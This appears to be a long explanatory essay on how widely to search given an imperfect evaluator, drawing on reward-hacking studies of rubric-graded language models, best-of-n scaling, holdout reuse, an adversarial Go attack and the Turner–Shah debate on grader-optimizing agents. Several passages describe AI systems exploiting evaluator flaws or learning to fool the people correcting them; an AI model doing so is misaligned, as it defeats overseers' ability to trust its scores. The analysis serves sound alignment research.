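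The reasoner also has to recognise a trap before it ruins her, and to learn faster than the search finds new traps. FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised the second problem in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). If people correct a reward model while a developer trains an AI system against it, the system may find new exploits faster than they can correct the old ones, or learn to fool the people as well. FAR.AI also pointed to work from 2022 in which language models remained exploitable after a lot of training on adversarial examples. Those models are old now, but the problem doesn't depend on their particular weaknesses.

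### Asking several evaluators

An investor who requires several judges to agree is better protected when the judges have different flaws. Suppose one option in 1,000 fools each of three judges. If their flaws are unrelated, only one option in a billion fools all three, and she can search almost as widely as she likes. If half of the options that fool each judge exploit a flaw that all three share, about one option in 2,000 fools the whole panel. Those options would still fool the panel if she added a hundred more judges with the same flaw.

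The investor should therefore look for judges who go wrong for different reasons, even if each is somewhat less accurate. Such judges are hard to find when the candidates all learned from the same experience. Bakshi and Bose found that five reward models trained on the same data disagreed far too little to reveal their true errors. She has the same problem if she consults three partners from her old firm.

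A panel also rejects good proposals. If each judge wrongly rejects a fifth of them, independently of the others, all three judges accept only 51%. She can make up for this by reading about twice as many proposals, provided that they are easy to obtain and review and that the panel catches the traps.

Turner doubts that a panel of judges would solve the problem for an AI system that is trying to get a high score. Part of the system would still be searching for a way to trick every judge, while each judge tried not to be fooled. Adding judges would only make such a trick harder to find.

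### Exact checkers and incomplete standards

In some fields, a reasoner can replace judgement with an exact check. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Unless the checker has a bug, it will reject an invalid proof, however persuasively written. Someone who needs a proof of a particular theorem can therefore search as widely as she likes and take the first one that passes.

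The remaining risk is that the programmer asked for the wrong thing. Suppose she wants a program that sorts a list, and requires a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so she must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A wide search tends to find such gaps, because it is much easier to return an empty list than to sort the input. Still, a specification is often much shorter than the programs it applies to, so she can inspect it more closely than she could inspect every program.

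Few decisions allow an exact check of what matters. The investor can verify that a company had $2 million in the bank last Friday, but not that it will make a profit. If she selects heavily on what she can verify, she may end up with companies that are good at having cash on hand when she checks, whether or not they will make a profit.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of failure: a judge who misapplies the standard and a standard that leaves something out. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things to look for in the answer, and a second language model, the verifier, decided which items the answer satisfied. Training repeatedly adjusts the first model to produce high-scoring answers more often, rather than choosing among listed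 options, so the number of training steps corresponds to the breadth of a search.

In each field, they trained once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one, and used three leading models from different companies as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, they counted the rubric items that the verifier had newly credited but the whole panel rejected. They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

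| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel (medical) | 83% | 92% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected (medical) | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected (science) | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |
| HealthBench score (medical) | peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell | still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

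With the weak verifier, the model lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench by step 450, while the verifier's own scores kept rising. So a better evaluator allowed a longer search, and a difference of nine percentage points in agreement was enough to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, so chance may have affected the exact figures, but the weak verifier failed in the same way with two larger models.

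They also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak verifier's scores did not show when to stop.

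The strong verifier's success looks much less impressive when answers are judged without the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 86% of questions, but the same panel preferred the original model's on 78% when it judged the answers as a whole. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

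The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to faults it should avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer mentions, but can hardly list every way an answer can mislead. HealthBench also puts most of its weight (76%) on things to include, so the same gap may partly explain its rising score. The strong verifier still roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions, and cut it by four fifths on science questions.

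The two verifiers also made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, assumed something the answer never stated, or took a related idea for the right one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions. This suggests that many language models share these flaws, though it doesn't show that both verifiers would wrongly accept the same answers. A single language model described all the mistakes before the researchers sorted them, which may have made the two sets look more alike than they were.

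### Improving one's own judgement

Dai's own evaluator is a mixture of gut feeling, explicit reasoning, philosophy and remembered conclusions. He listed what he does to improve it, including looking for patterns in his own and other people's mistakes. Other people's mistakes are especially useful because he can learn from them without suffering the consequences, and they include disasters he couldn't have survived. However, he hears mostly about the dramatic ones, so he may guard against cults but overlook more ordinary mistakes that slowly waste ten years.

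He also thinks through ethical dilemmas and tries to settle conflicts between the parts of his judgement. When a plan feels wonderful but the arithmetic is bad, either the feeling or the arithmetic is probably wrong, and he can find the error before he acts. Turner described how such conflicts can stay hidden. Someone who wants a gold laptop tells himself that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. His desire for luxury has in effect shaped an argument to appeal to his concern for others. A person who checks whether he thought of the generous reasons only after he wanted the laptop has a fair chance of catching this. But settling a conflict can also make a person's judgement worse if he suppresses the part that was right.

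Dai also talks to other people, but selectively. A friend who doesn't share his blind spots can see a flaw he misses. But friends also bring plans and arguments, some of which he will find persuasive. Like the investor interviewing advisers, he has to use the judgement he hopes to correct to choose whom to trust. It probably helps to choose these people before he has a particular plan in mind, so that he can't pick the ones who will approve of it.

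His other methods are studying philosophy and practising explicit reasoning. These may help most when someone's standard is unclear, but they are the hardest to check, because someone who changes her ethical theory also changes what she counts as a mistake, whereas an investor can measure her progress by counting the traps she still falls for.

### Whether anyone can secure an evaluator

Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator that is secure against an equally capable searcher that is trying to get a high score, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. Judging an honest plan is usually easier than inventing one, but he argued that this advantage disappears when the searcher knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to fool it. Making both smarter wouldn't help, because the searcher would also get better at finding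 flaws.

FAR.AI describes a 2022 experiment that gives his view some support. Researchers trained an opponent to play the board game Go against a program called KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and the attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. KataGo's developers had every reason to make it hard to beat, and it had trained by playing enormous numbers of games against itself, but those games seem never to have reached the positions it evaluated poorly.

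Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, replied that an evaluator can have flaws and still be robust enough, so long as the searcher can't exploit them. FAR.AI used a similarly modest standard in early 2023 when it estimated the chance of solving the problem. It would count AI systems as secure if nobody could in practice exploit them to cause a catastrophe, even if people could still trick them into somewhat bad trades. Its subjective guesses were a 20% chance of success before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of success afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever succeeds.

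In his next essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner answers that an agent's values don't have to withstand attack if the agent isn't trying to get a high score from them. An agent that values learning will avoid plans that would fool it about learning, because following them would mean learning less. Shah doubted that this removes the need for good judgement. He imagined an AI system that really wants to make diamonds and thinks of a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. The system still has to decide how impure a diamond can be, even though it isn't trying to trick itself. If it keeps looking for savings, it will keep having to judge borderline cases, where its idea of a diamond is least reliable.

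Turner and Shah can both be right, because they have different searchers in mind. If the investor draws 100 proposals at random and wants at most a 1% chance of meeting a trap, meaning a proposal that badly fools her evaluator, then no more than about one proposal in 10,000 can be a trap. People may well be able to reach that standard, although she would need to check about 30,000 ordinary proposals without finding a trap to be fairly sure she had reached it. However low the rate of traps among ordinary proposals, it doesn't protect her from a rival who studies her reactions and builds a proposal around them, because he doesn't have to wait for a trap to turn up by chance.

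## Dividing a limited budget between more options and better judgement

The investor's time is limited, so the more closely she checks each proposal, the fewer she can consider. The best way to divide her time depends on whether her mistakes cancel out over repeated checks and how likely the pile is to contain a trap.

### Spreading a hundred readings

Suppose she can afford 100 readings, where a reading is any fresh piece of evidence about one proposal, such as a call to one of the company's customers. Each reading gives the proposal's true value plus an independent error. The true values follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and the errors follow one with a variance of 4, so a single reading is mostly noise. If she considers k proposals and averages 100/k readings of each, the variance of her error is k/25. The proposal with the highest average is then worth

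m(k) / √(1 + k/25)

on average, where m(k) is the average highest value among k draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top of the fraction grows as she considers more proposals, and the bottom grows as she looks at each one less closely.

| Proposals | Readings of each | Average true value of her pick | Average true value if some of the error repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
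| 100 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.06 | 0.79 |

She does best with about 20 proposals, though 10 to 50 brings her within 7% of that result. The last column assumes that a quarter of the error variance comes from something that affects every reading of a proposal, such as her liking for its founder. Rereading then removes less of the error, and she does best with about 40 proposals and two or three readings of each. She would gain more from finding a kind of reading that her liking for the founder doesn't affect.

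The average true value of her pick is also m(k) multiplied by the correlation between her scores and true value, so improving one increases the gain from improving the other. Going from 10 proposals to 100 adds 0.97 to m(k). This raises the average true value of the pick by 0.44 for an investor whose scores have a correlation of 0.45 with true value, and by 0.87 for one whose correlation is 0.9. Better judgement is therefore a reason to search more widely even when there are no traps to avoid.

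### The breadth–depth dilemma

Psychologists and neuroscientists study this choice as the breadth–depth dilemma. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) models a decision maker choosing among options whose probabilities of success are unknown. She knows only how such probabilities are distributed. She has C samples, each of which shows one success or failure of one option. She must assign all of them before she sees any results, as a student enrols in courses before they start. She then picks the option with the highest estimated probability of success.

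Suppose a reasoner divides C samples equally among the options she considers, and each option's probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 before she samples it. If she has up to about five samples, she should use each on a different option. With many more, the best number of options approaches √C, each sampled about √C times, so with 100 times as many samples she should consider only about ten times as many options. If she has 100 samples, for example, she should try ten options ten times each rather than 100 options once each.

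The right balance also depends on how common good options are. With 20 samples, she should try about five options if most are good, but about ten if most are bad, because she first has to find a good one. An even split does almost as well as the best uneven one. In the worst case that Moreno-Bote and colleagues found, she loses about 10% of her reward by following the simple rule.

The square root is only a rough guide. The number of options grew as the 0.64 power of the budget when good options were rare, and as the 0.35 power when the samples had normally distributed noise. The investor's model gives a different answer again. A success rate can't exceed 100%, but her true values have no upper limit, so a larger pile of proposals can always contain a better one. If her budget rises from 100 readings to 1,000, the best number of proposals rises from about 20 to about 100. Someone looking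 for a rare, enormous success should spread a large budget more widely than the square-root rule suggests.

People follow this pattern fairly well. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022) gave participants between 2 and 32 coins to buy sample apricots from up to 32 suppliers. The participants then chose one supplier for a purchase of 100 apricots. With two or three coins, they tried nearly as many suppliers as they could, and with 32 coins they tried about 13. The number of suppliers grew roughly as the ¾ power of the budget, which is close to the best policy for budgets this small.

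The participants adjusted too little to the supply of good apricots. Their power fell from 0.80 when good suppliers were rare to 0.69 when they were common, while the best power fell from 0.88 to 0.61. Vidal and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how extreme a rich or poor environment is.

Outside the laboratory, people quickly narrow a large set of options to between two and five, according to research cited in *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (2022). A similar narrowing can make sense when planning several steps ahead. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2022) finds that an agent with limited capacity should usually consider only two branches at each step and follow them far ahead.

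All these results assume that nobody has manipulated the samples. No supplier in the experiment could improve the apricots it sent for tasting, so a participant who bought more samples from one supplier always learned more about it.

### Screening many and checking a few

The investor can do better if she uses early results to decide which proposals to read again. Suppose she reads 50 proposals once each, keeps the ten with the highest scores and uses her other 50 readings to read each of those five more times. She then ranks the ten by the average of all six readings. Her pick is worth about 1.6 on average, compared with 1.39 for the best plan fixed in advance. Moreno-Bote and colleagues found the same pattern when they let a decision maker sample in waves. The best plan sampled many options in the first wave, then narrowed to the most promising ones in later waves. The square-root rule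 still came within 9% of this plan.

The second stage needs fresh evidence. The ten finalists score about 3.0 on average at the first reading but are worth only about 0.6, because the investor kept them partly for their lucky errors. New readings have no such bias. If she only rereads her notes, she will repeat the same errors and may become more confident without good reason.

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more general rule for deciding what to check. The value of a computation is how much it improves the choice on average, minus a penalty for the time and effort it takes. A check that can't change the choice doesn't help the decision, even if the reasoner would learn a lot from it.

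Suppose the investor estimates three finalists at 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and checking one would shift its estimate up or down by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.63. Checking the second improves her choice by about 0.10 on average, because its estimate might rise above the first's. Checking the first is worth the same, because its estimate might fall below the second's. Checking the third is worth less than 0.02. She should check one of the top two if the check costs less than 0.10, and otherwise choose the first without checking.

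Calculating the value of every possible series of checks would take longer than the decision is worth, so Russell and Wefald proposed considering one step at a time, as if the reasoner would act immediately afterwards. This shortcut can make her stop too early. For example, she may skip two phone calls because neither alone could change her choice, even though both together could.

The rule also depends on what she believes about her own errors. If she thinks they are all small, a proposal that looks far better than the rest seems hardly worth checking, because no plausible result would change her mind. But an adversarial proposal also looks far better than the rest, so to value the check correctly she has to allow some chance that the clear winner is a trap.

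### Improve first, then widen

The earlier V(n) model, in which the investor loses 10 if the pile contains any adversarial option, quantifies that chance. The table gives her average result for two search breadths and two levels of judgement.

| Share of options that can fool her | 27 options | 200 options |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1.11 | −0.22 |
| One in 10,000 | 1.38 | 1.71 |

She gains 0.27 if she only improves her judgement and loses 1.33 if she only widens her search. If she does both, she gains 0.60, more than twice the gain from better judgement alone. The two changes therefore reinforce each other, but she has to improve her judgement first, because an investor who widens her search first may run out of money before her judgement catches up.

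She can get most of this improvement with few audits by checking only the proposal she is about to choose. Suppose an audit recognises nine in ten adversarial proposals and never rejects an ordinary one. Auditing all 100 proposals in a pile would raise her average result from 0.65 to 1.66. She gets the same result if she audits only the highest-scoring proposal and moves to the next highest whenever one fails, because adversarial proposals she would never have chosen don't affect her result. This takes about 1.1 audits per search on average. Reading another 100 proposals would add only 0.17, even if none were adversarial.

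But because she moves on to the next proposal after each failure, she is also searching for one that passes the audit. A pile of 10,000 proposals contains about ten traps, and there is a 63% chance that at least one would pass. The audit also has to be able to catch errors that she misses, or it doesn't help.

### How much breadth more evidence buys

An investor can sometimes use the same evidence to judge many options. Suppose she wants a rule for predicting which businesses will succeed, and tests several possible rules on the records of past businesses. Testing another rule on the same records takes almost no extra work, but each rule she adds makes it more likely that a bad one will score well by luck.

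If she writes down n rules before she sees any results, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits this risk. With N records, the chance that at least one rule's accuracy on the records differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2n e^(−2Nε²).

To be 95% sure that all n rules have a measured accuracy within five percentage points of their true accuracy, she needs about 200 ln(40n) records. That is about 1,200 records for ten rules, 2,100 for 1,000 rules and 3,500 for a million. Multiplying the number of rules by ten requires only about 460 more records, so a moderate increase in records lets her search far more rules.

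This guarantee fails if she uses the scores to decide which rule to try next. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes this problem in machine-learning competitions where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their score each time. An entrant can learn the peculiarities of the test data from the scores alone.

Suppose an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best list scores about 51.6%, so a blind search gives him a false advantage of about 1.6 percentage points. But he can also reverse every list that scored below 50% and answer each question by a majority vote among the lists. This combined list scores about 60%, although he would still get only half of any new questions right. To keep his false advantage down to 1.6 points, the organisers would need about 400,000 questions. The number of questions they need grows in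 proportion to the number of lists he submits, whereas in a blind search it grows with the logarithm of that number.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, so that he learns much less from each attempt. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). When an analyst tests an idea on her own data, the method compares her result with the result on protected test data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, she learns only that they roughly agree. Otherwise, she gets the protected result with random noise added. This lets her reuse the test data many more times before its results become misleading.

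A simpler protection is to set aside some of the records and use them only once, at the end. Similarly, if a founder has revised his pitch in response to the investor's reactions, she can ask someone the founder has never met to judge the final version. The records set aside still won't reveal a trap that is too rare to appear in them.

### When the best wrong answer overtakes the best right one

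For questions with right and wrong answers, the scores contain some information about how widely to search. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The outcome depends mainly on which kind scores higher on average when there are few answers, and on which kind more often gets extremely high scores when there are many. If both kinds of score follow normal distributions with different averages and spreads, the outcome can follow four patterns as the number of answers grows.

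| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Success as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls |

In the second pattern, Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its average. Let μc and σc be the average and standard deviation of the scores of right answers, and μw and σw those of wrong ones. Setting the two highest scores equal gives the turnover point

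n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

If the standard deviations differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the averages are 2 apart, 90 when they are 3 apart and 3,000 when they are 4 apart. Halving the difference in standard deviations has the same effect as doubling the gap between the averages, so either change would raise n* from about 7 to about 3,000. Slightly reducing an evaluator's largest overestimates can therefore allow a much wider search, even if its average scores don't change.

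The formula only roughly locates the best n. Suppose the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. Then n* is about 7. If half of all answers are right, the success rate peaks at about 73% with five answers, falls to about 59% with 32 and is below 50% with 100. If only a tenth are right, it peaks at about 23% with eight answers. The formula gives the same n* in both cases because it leaves out how common right answers are.

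Even when an imperfect evaluator's chance of failure approaches zero as the number of answers n grows, it falls more slowly than a perfect evaluator's. A perfect evaluator fails only if all n answers are wrong, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n. With an imperfect evaluator and normally distributed scores, the chance of failure shrinks only as a power of n. Much of a large search budget may therefore improve accuracy very little.

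Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a rule for stopping early without knowing which answers are right. As scores come in, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to them and treats the group with the higher average as the right answers. The program stops once it has at least 32 answers, the lower-scoring group has the wider spread, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of answers so far.

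They tested the rule on 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, with 10,000 answers to each. With the reward model most prone to this failure, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation where ordinary best-of-n got worse. Where a wider search kept helping, the rule didn't improve accuracy, and in principle it can stop too soon.

The rule needs at least 32 answers, so it is useless when success peaks at five. It also depends on right answers scoring higher on average than wrong ones, which they did in about 89% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. Like any test on a small sample, it misses rare traps.

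### Experiments that varied breadth and judgement

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of options and the strictness of the check in the same experiment. A small language model wrote either 8 or 32 programs for each programming problem. The researchers used a check to select programs, then trained the model again on a fixed number of those selected. The strict check kept only programs that passed every test, while the lenient one kept programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all. The table gives the improvement on 150 new problems, in percentage points, compared with using the lenient check and 8 programs per problem.

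| | 8 programs per problem | 32 programs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient check | 0 | +0.3 |
| Strict check | +2.1 | +3.7 |

The strict check with 8 programs beat the lenient one with 32 by 1.78 points, and it won in all eight repetitions of the training. Quadrupling the number of programs added 1.6 points with the strict check, but the effect with the lenient check was too small to distinguish from chance. As in the investor's model, a wider search helped only when judgement was good, so good judgement made more difference in a wider search.

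However, the experiment favoured the strict check, partly because the lenient check rejected every program that passed all the tests and so kept only wrong ones. In a separate comparison at the same breadth, the strict check beat this lenient check by 3.0 points, but beat one that accepted any program passing at least half of the tests by only 1.0. The 1.78-point lead therefore probably overstates what strictness would gain over a more natural lenient check.

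The stricter check also took no extra work per program, because both checks ran the same tests. The investor usually can't make her judgement both stricter and more accurate without extra work.

The outcome was a retrained model, too, and training can tolerate mistakes that a single choice can't. In another test, Zhou and colleagues discarded three quarters of the right programs for each problem and still had enough left to fill the same training quota. This made no measurable difference, but replacing a quarter of the right programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.6 points. An investor choosing one business may not have enough good proposals to discard most of them.

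Zhou and colleagues also mention two findings that count against strict checks in training. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on rewards with up to 15% errors came within two percentage points of one trained on error-free rewards. Gureja and colleagues (2025) found that requiring programs to pass every model-written test excluded useful ones.

For a single choice, the penalty for a mistake can limit the search to a handful of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the first tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. The best maximum number of attempts was often below ten, even though using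 more computation lost no points. When a mistake lost more points than a success earned, the best maximum for a weak model could be zero.

Later attempts are riskier because they come mostly on the harder problems. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 50% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 87% of the time, but one that passes only on the tenth is correct just 18% of the time, because nine failures suggest that the problem is hard. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the programmer should give up after four attempts. An investor who has rejected twenty proposals in one industry should be similarly suspicious of the first one that passes her checks.

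Better checking doesn't always deserve the next part of the budget, though. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for an evaluator that accepts or rejects each option, followed by a random pick from those it accepts. Let p be the chance that an option is right, τ the chance that the evaluator accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each option is then right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The chance of ending up with a right option is

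(a/s)[1 − (1 − s)^n].

As n grows, this approaches a/s, the share of accepted options that are right. The table takes p as 20% and τ as 90%.

| Options | Chance of success if f is 10% | Chance of success if f is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 32% |
| 4 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 66% | 75% |
| 20 | 69% | 81% |

Going from one option to two adds 13 percentage points even with the worse evaluator, while halving f adds nothing when there is only one option. At ten options, however, doubling the search adds 3 points, while halving f adds 9. In this model, someone who has considered very few options should look for more, and someone who already has many should improve her evaluator.

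With a single option, a check can do harm, because rejecting a good option leaves nothing to choose. Iyengar used published data on an AI agent that repaired software and a language model that judged its repairs. With one attempt per problem, submitting every repair succeeded 32.5% of the time, but submitting only those that the judge rated above 0.5 succeeded 25.1% of the time. The best policy Iyengar found used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more.

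More checking also fails when the checks make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared one judgement per answer with a majority of nine, using eight language models as judges. On a set of maths problems, the extra judgements changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the extra judgements added 1.2 points with 4 answers to choose from, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. But when each judgement used as much of the budget as a new answer, always using nine did worse than always using one on both sets of problems.

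A fixed rule for splitting the budget therefore works in some settings but not others. Singhi and colleagues (2025) fitted a rule that responds to a budget 100 times larger by generating about 14 times as many answers and running 6 times as many checks on each. Iyengar's adaptation of their rule was nearly perfect on the maths problems but lost 1.2 points on the science questions.

Iyengar's alternative uses a sample of problems with known answers to estimate how often the generator is right and how the evaluator's mistakes overlap, then picks the split with the highest predicted success rate. On new problems, the method came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight. Its predicted success rates were often several points off, but the errors were similar for all the splits, so they hardly changed the ranking.

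The method needs dozens or hundreds of past problems with known answers, and new measurements whenever the generator or evaluator changes. The investor has fewer cases, but she can still ask an adviser to judge old proposals whose outcomes she knows and he doesn't. If he skims all of them in one trial and studies a random few in another, she can compare his choices in each with what happened to the businesses.

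## Changing where the plans come from

In the investor's model, p is the share of the proposals reaching her that would badly fool her. She can lower p by judging better, but she would benefit just as much if the founders of ruinous businesses stopped writing to her. So a third response to adversarial options is to change the generator so that it seldom produces them.

Dai's first remedy partly covered this, since he meant to choose where to search as well as how widely. Turner went further in thinking that an agent with the right aims would seldom think of adversarial options, so nobody would have to build an evaluator that could withstand them.

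### The two children

Turner starts his argument by imagining a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can change him in one of two ways. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces what Turner calls value-child. Or she can make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, which produces evaluation-child.

Each day, evaluation-child thinks of some plans, imagines how his mother would rate them and follows the one with the highest rating. At first he does his schoolwork, just as value-child does. But his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and as the boy learns more about her, the mother he imagines starts to give slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. He works a little less and spends more time there. Eventually he understands her judgement well enough to look for its flaws. He discovers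 that the imagined mother gives a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to a plan to cover a blackboard with certain scribbles and tilt his head at 63 degrees. He follows this plan because he cares only about the rating.

Value-child would reject the scribbles if he thought of them, because they involve no hard work. More importantly for Turner, value-child has no reason to look for them.

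Turner calls evaluation-child a grader-optimizer, an agent whose main aim is a high score from some evaluator. Using an evaluator doesn't make someone a grader-optimizer. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he isn't one, because he wants the two of them to have fun. He would be one if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. A grader-optimizer also doesn't have to tamper with the evaluator. Evaluation-child never does anything to his mother, but only looks for plans that she would overrate.

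Suppose the investor hires two people to find businesses for her. She pays one according to the scores she gives his proposals, and the other with a share of the eventual profits. The first gains by studying her tastes, while the second gains by studying businesses. The first one's proposals will therefore contain far more traps, even if the two are equally clever and she judges all the proposals in the same way.

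Turner also described how value-child might come up with a plan. The boy arrives at school and his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that he will daydream about it in his maths class, identifies the conversation as the cause, and makes an excuse to leave. He compares hardly any plans. He thinks of this one because he noticed a threat to something he cares about and looked for its cause, and a plan found that way will probably be about paying attention in class.

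Turner thinks that most human planning is like this. He usually considers at most three plans, and he thinks the quality of his planning depends mostly on the habits of thought that bring those plans to mind.

### Judging a search method before using it

Hebbar's agent decided against a wide search because it expected the search to find plans that would fool it. Turner's argument also depends on the agent considering what would happen if it generated its plans by a particular method, as well as what would happen if it carried out a particular plan.

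The investor can take this step even if she can't recognise a trap. In her first example, she only needs to know how common traps are to calculate that she would lose $73,000 on average by reading 1,000 proposals and choosing the highest-scoring one.

Turner expects intelligent agents with almost any aim to reason like this. His example is an AI system that wants to make diamonds. It could imagine a superintelligent manipulator in great detail, or it could improve its manufacturing process. It predicts that imagining the manipulator would lead to fewer diamonds, so it thinks about manufacturing. Evaluation-child can make equally good predictions, but he draws the opposite conclusion because he is looking for a method that turns up overrated plans.

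The agent's prediction about a method can be wrong too. If the investor believes that one proposal in 50,000 is a trap when the true figure is one in 500, she will expect to make about $95,000 by reading 1,000 proposals but will lose $73,000. Still, judging methods is probably safer than judging plans. She compares a few methods rather than a thousand proposals, so an overestimate is less likely to decide her choice, and she uses the same method many times, so she can check it against her past results.

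### How value-child can still be fooled

A correspondent of Turner's suggested a way for value-child to go badly wrong. The boy reads some popular neuroscience, learns that changes to the brain can make people less distractible, asks a friend to operate on him, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen, and that value-child had overrated the plan. He also expected value-child to be fooled if someone who wanted him to stop working controlled what he saw. Turner claimed only that value-child doesn't seek out such plans on purpose.

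The protection this gives depends partly on how high an adversarial plan can score. Another participant modelled an agent that wants a high score but pays a cost for departing from what its generator would normally produce, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If D(a) is the chance that the generator produces option a, and s(a) is the option's score, this agent does best by choosing each option with a probability proportional to

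D(a) e^(s(a)).

Suppose one in a billion of the generator's plans is adversarial, and all the others have equal scores. If the adversarial plan scores 10 points higher than the rest, the agent chooses it about once in 45,000 decisions. If it scores 20 points higher, the agent chooses it about a third of the time, and if it scores 25 points higher, nearly always. The agent would choose the scribbles on the blackboard, which score 10 million points, however rare they were.

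An agent that draws only three plans from the same generator has at most a three-in-a-billion chance of choosing the adversarial one, however high that plan scores. So a good generator protects an agent best when the agent also searches narrowly. If the agent wants to search widely, it still needs an evaluator that doesn't give absurdly high scores.

### What selected the two or three plans

Shah replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make anyone safer, because something must have selected those plans from all the possible ones. If the investor unconsciously picked each of her three business ideas as the most appealing of 1,000 half-formed ones, her favourite of the three is in effect her favourite of 3,000. If one idea in 1,000 is a trap, there is a 95% chance that the 3,000 include at least one trap.

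Shah went through four reasons why a short list of plans might be safe:

- The plans resemble ones that people or AI systems have tried before. He thought this would help for a while, but people will eventually want plans that are new.
- The plans come from a safe subset of all plans. Then someone has to say what the subset is, and why the agent's plans would come from it.
- The agent's values select the plans. Then someone has to have given it the right values.
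- Nothing selects the plans very strongly. In that case, he thought, the agent probably isn't very capable.

Turner relies mainly on the third reason, so Shah asked how the mother would produce value-child. She might get "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse and worse. His plans are good by his own standards, so he hasn't fooled himself. His mother made the mistake when she gave him those standards. Shah's case of the slightly impure diamonds, in which an AI system isn't sure how impure a diamond can be, shows that an agent with nearly the right values can also have trouble applying them.

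Turner answered that values don't have to be exact. A person who loves candy has thousands of small habits involving it, and would still love it if he lost a few of them. Two students will probably both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning. Shah agreed that losing part of a value does little harm, but he worried that an AI system could acquire the wrong value. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the system for showing it to him, the system may come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its ability.

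One of Turner's defenders then argued that more has to go right with a grader-optimizer. The designer has to make the agent aim at the evaluator's scores and also find an evaluator that the agent can't exploit. With an agent that values diamonds, he only has to make it aim at diamonds. Shah accepted the comparison but thought that both difficulties arise because people find it hard to judge what an AI system is doing. Either design will fail if the trainer can't tell a diamond from a picture of one. If he can, he may already have most of what he needs for a sound evaluator.

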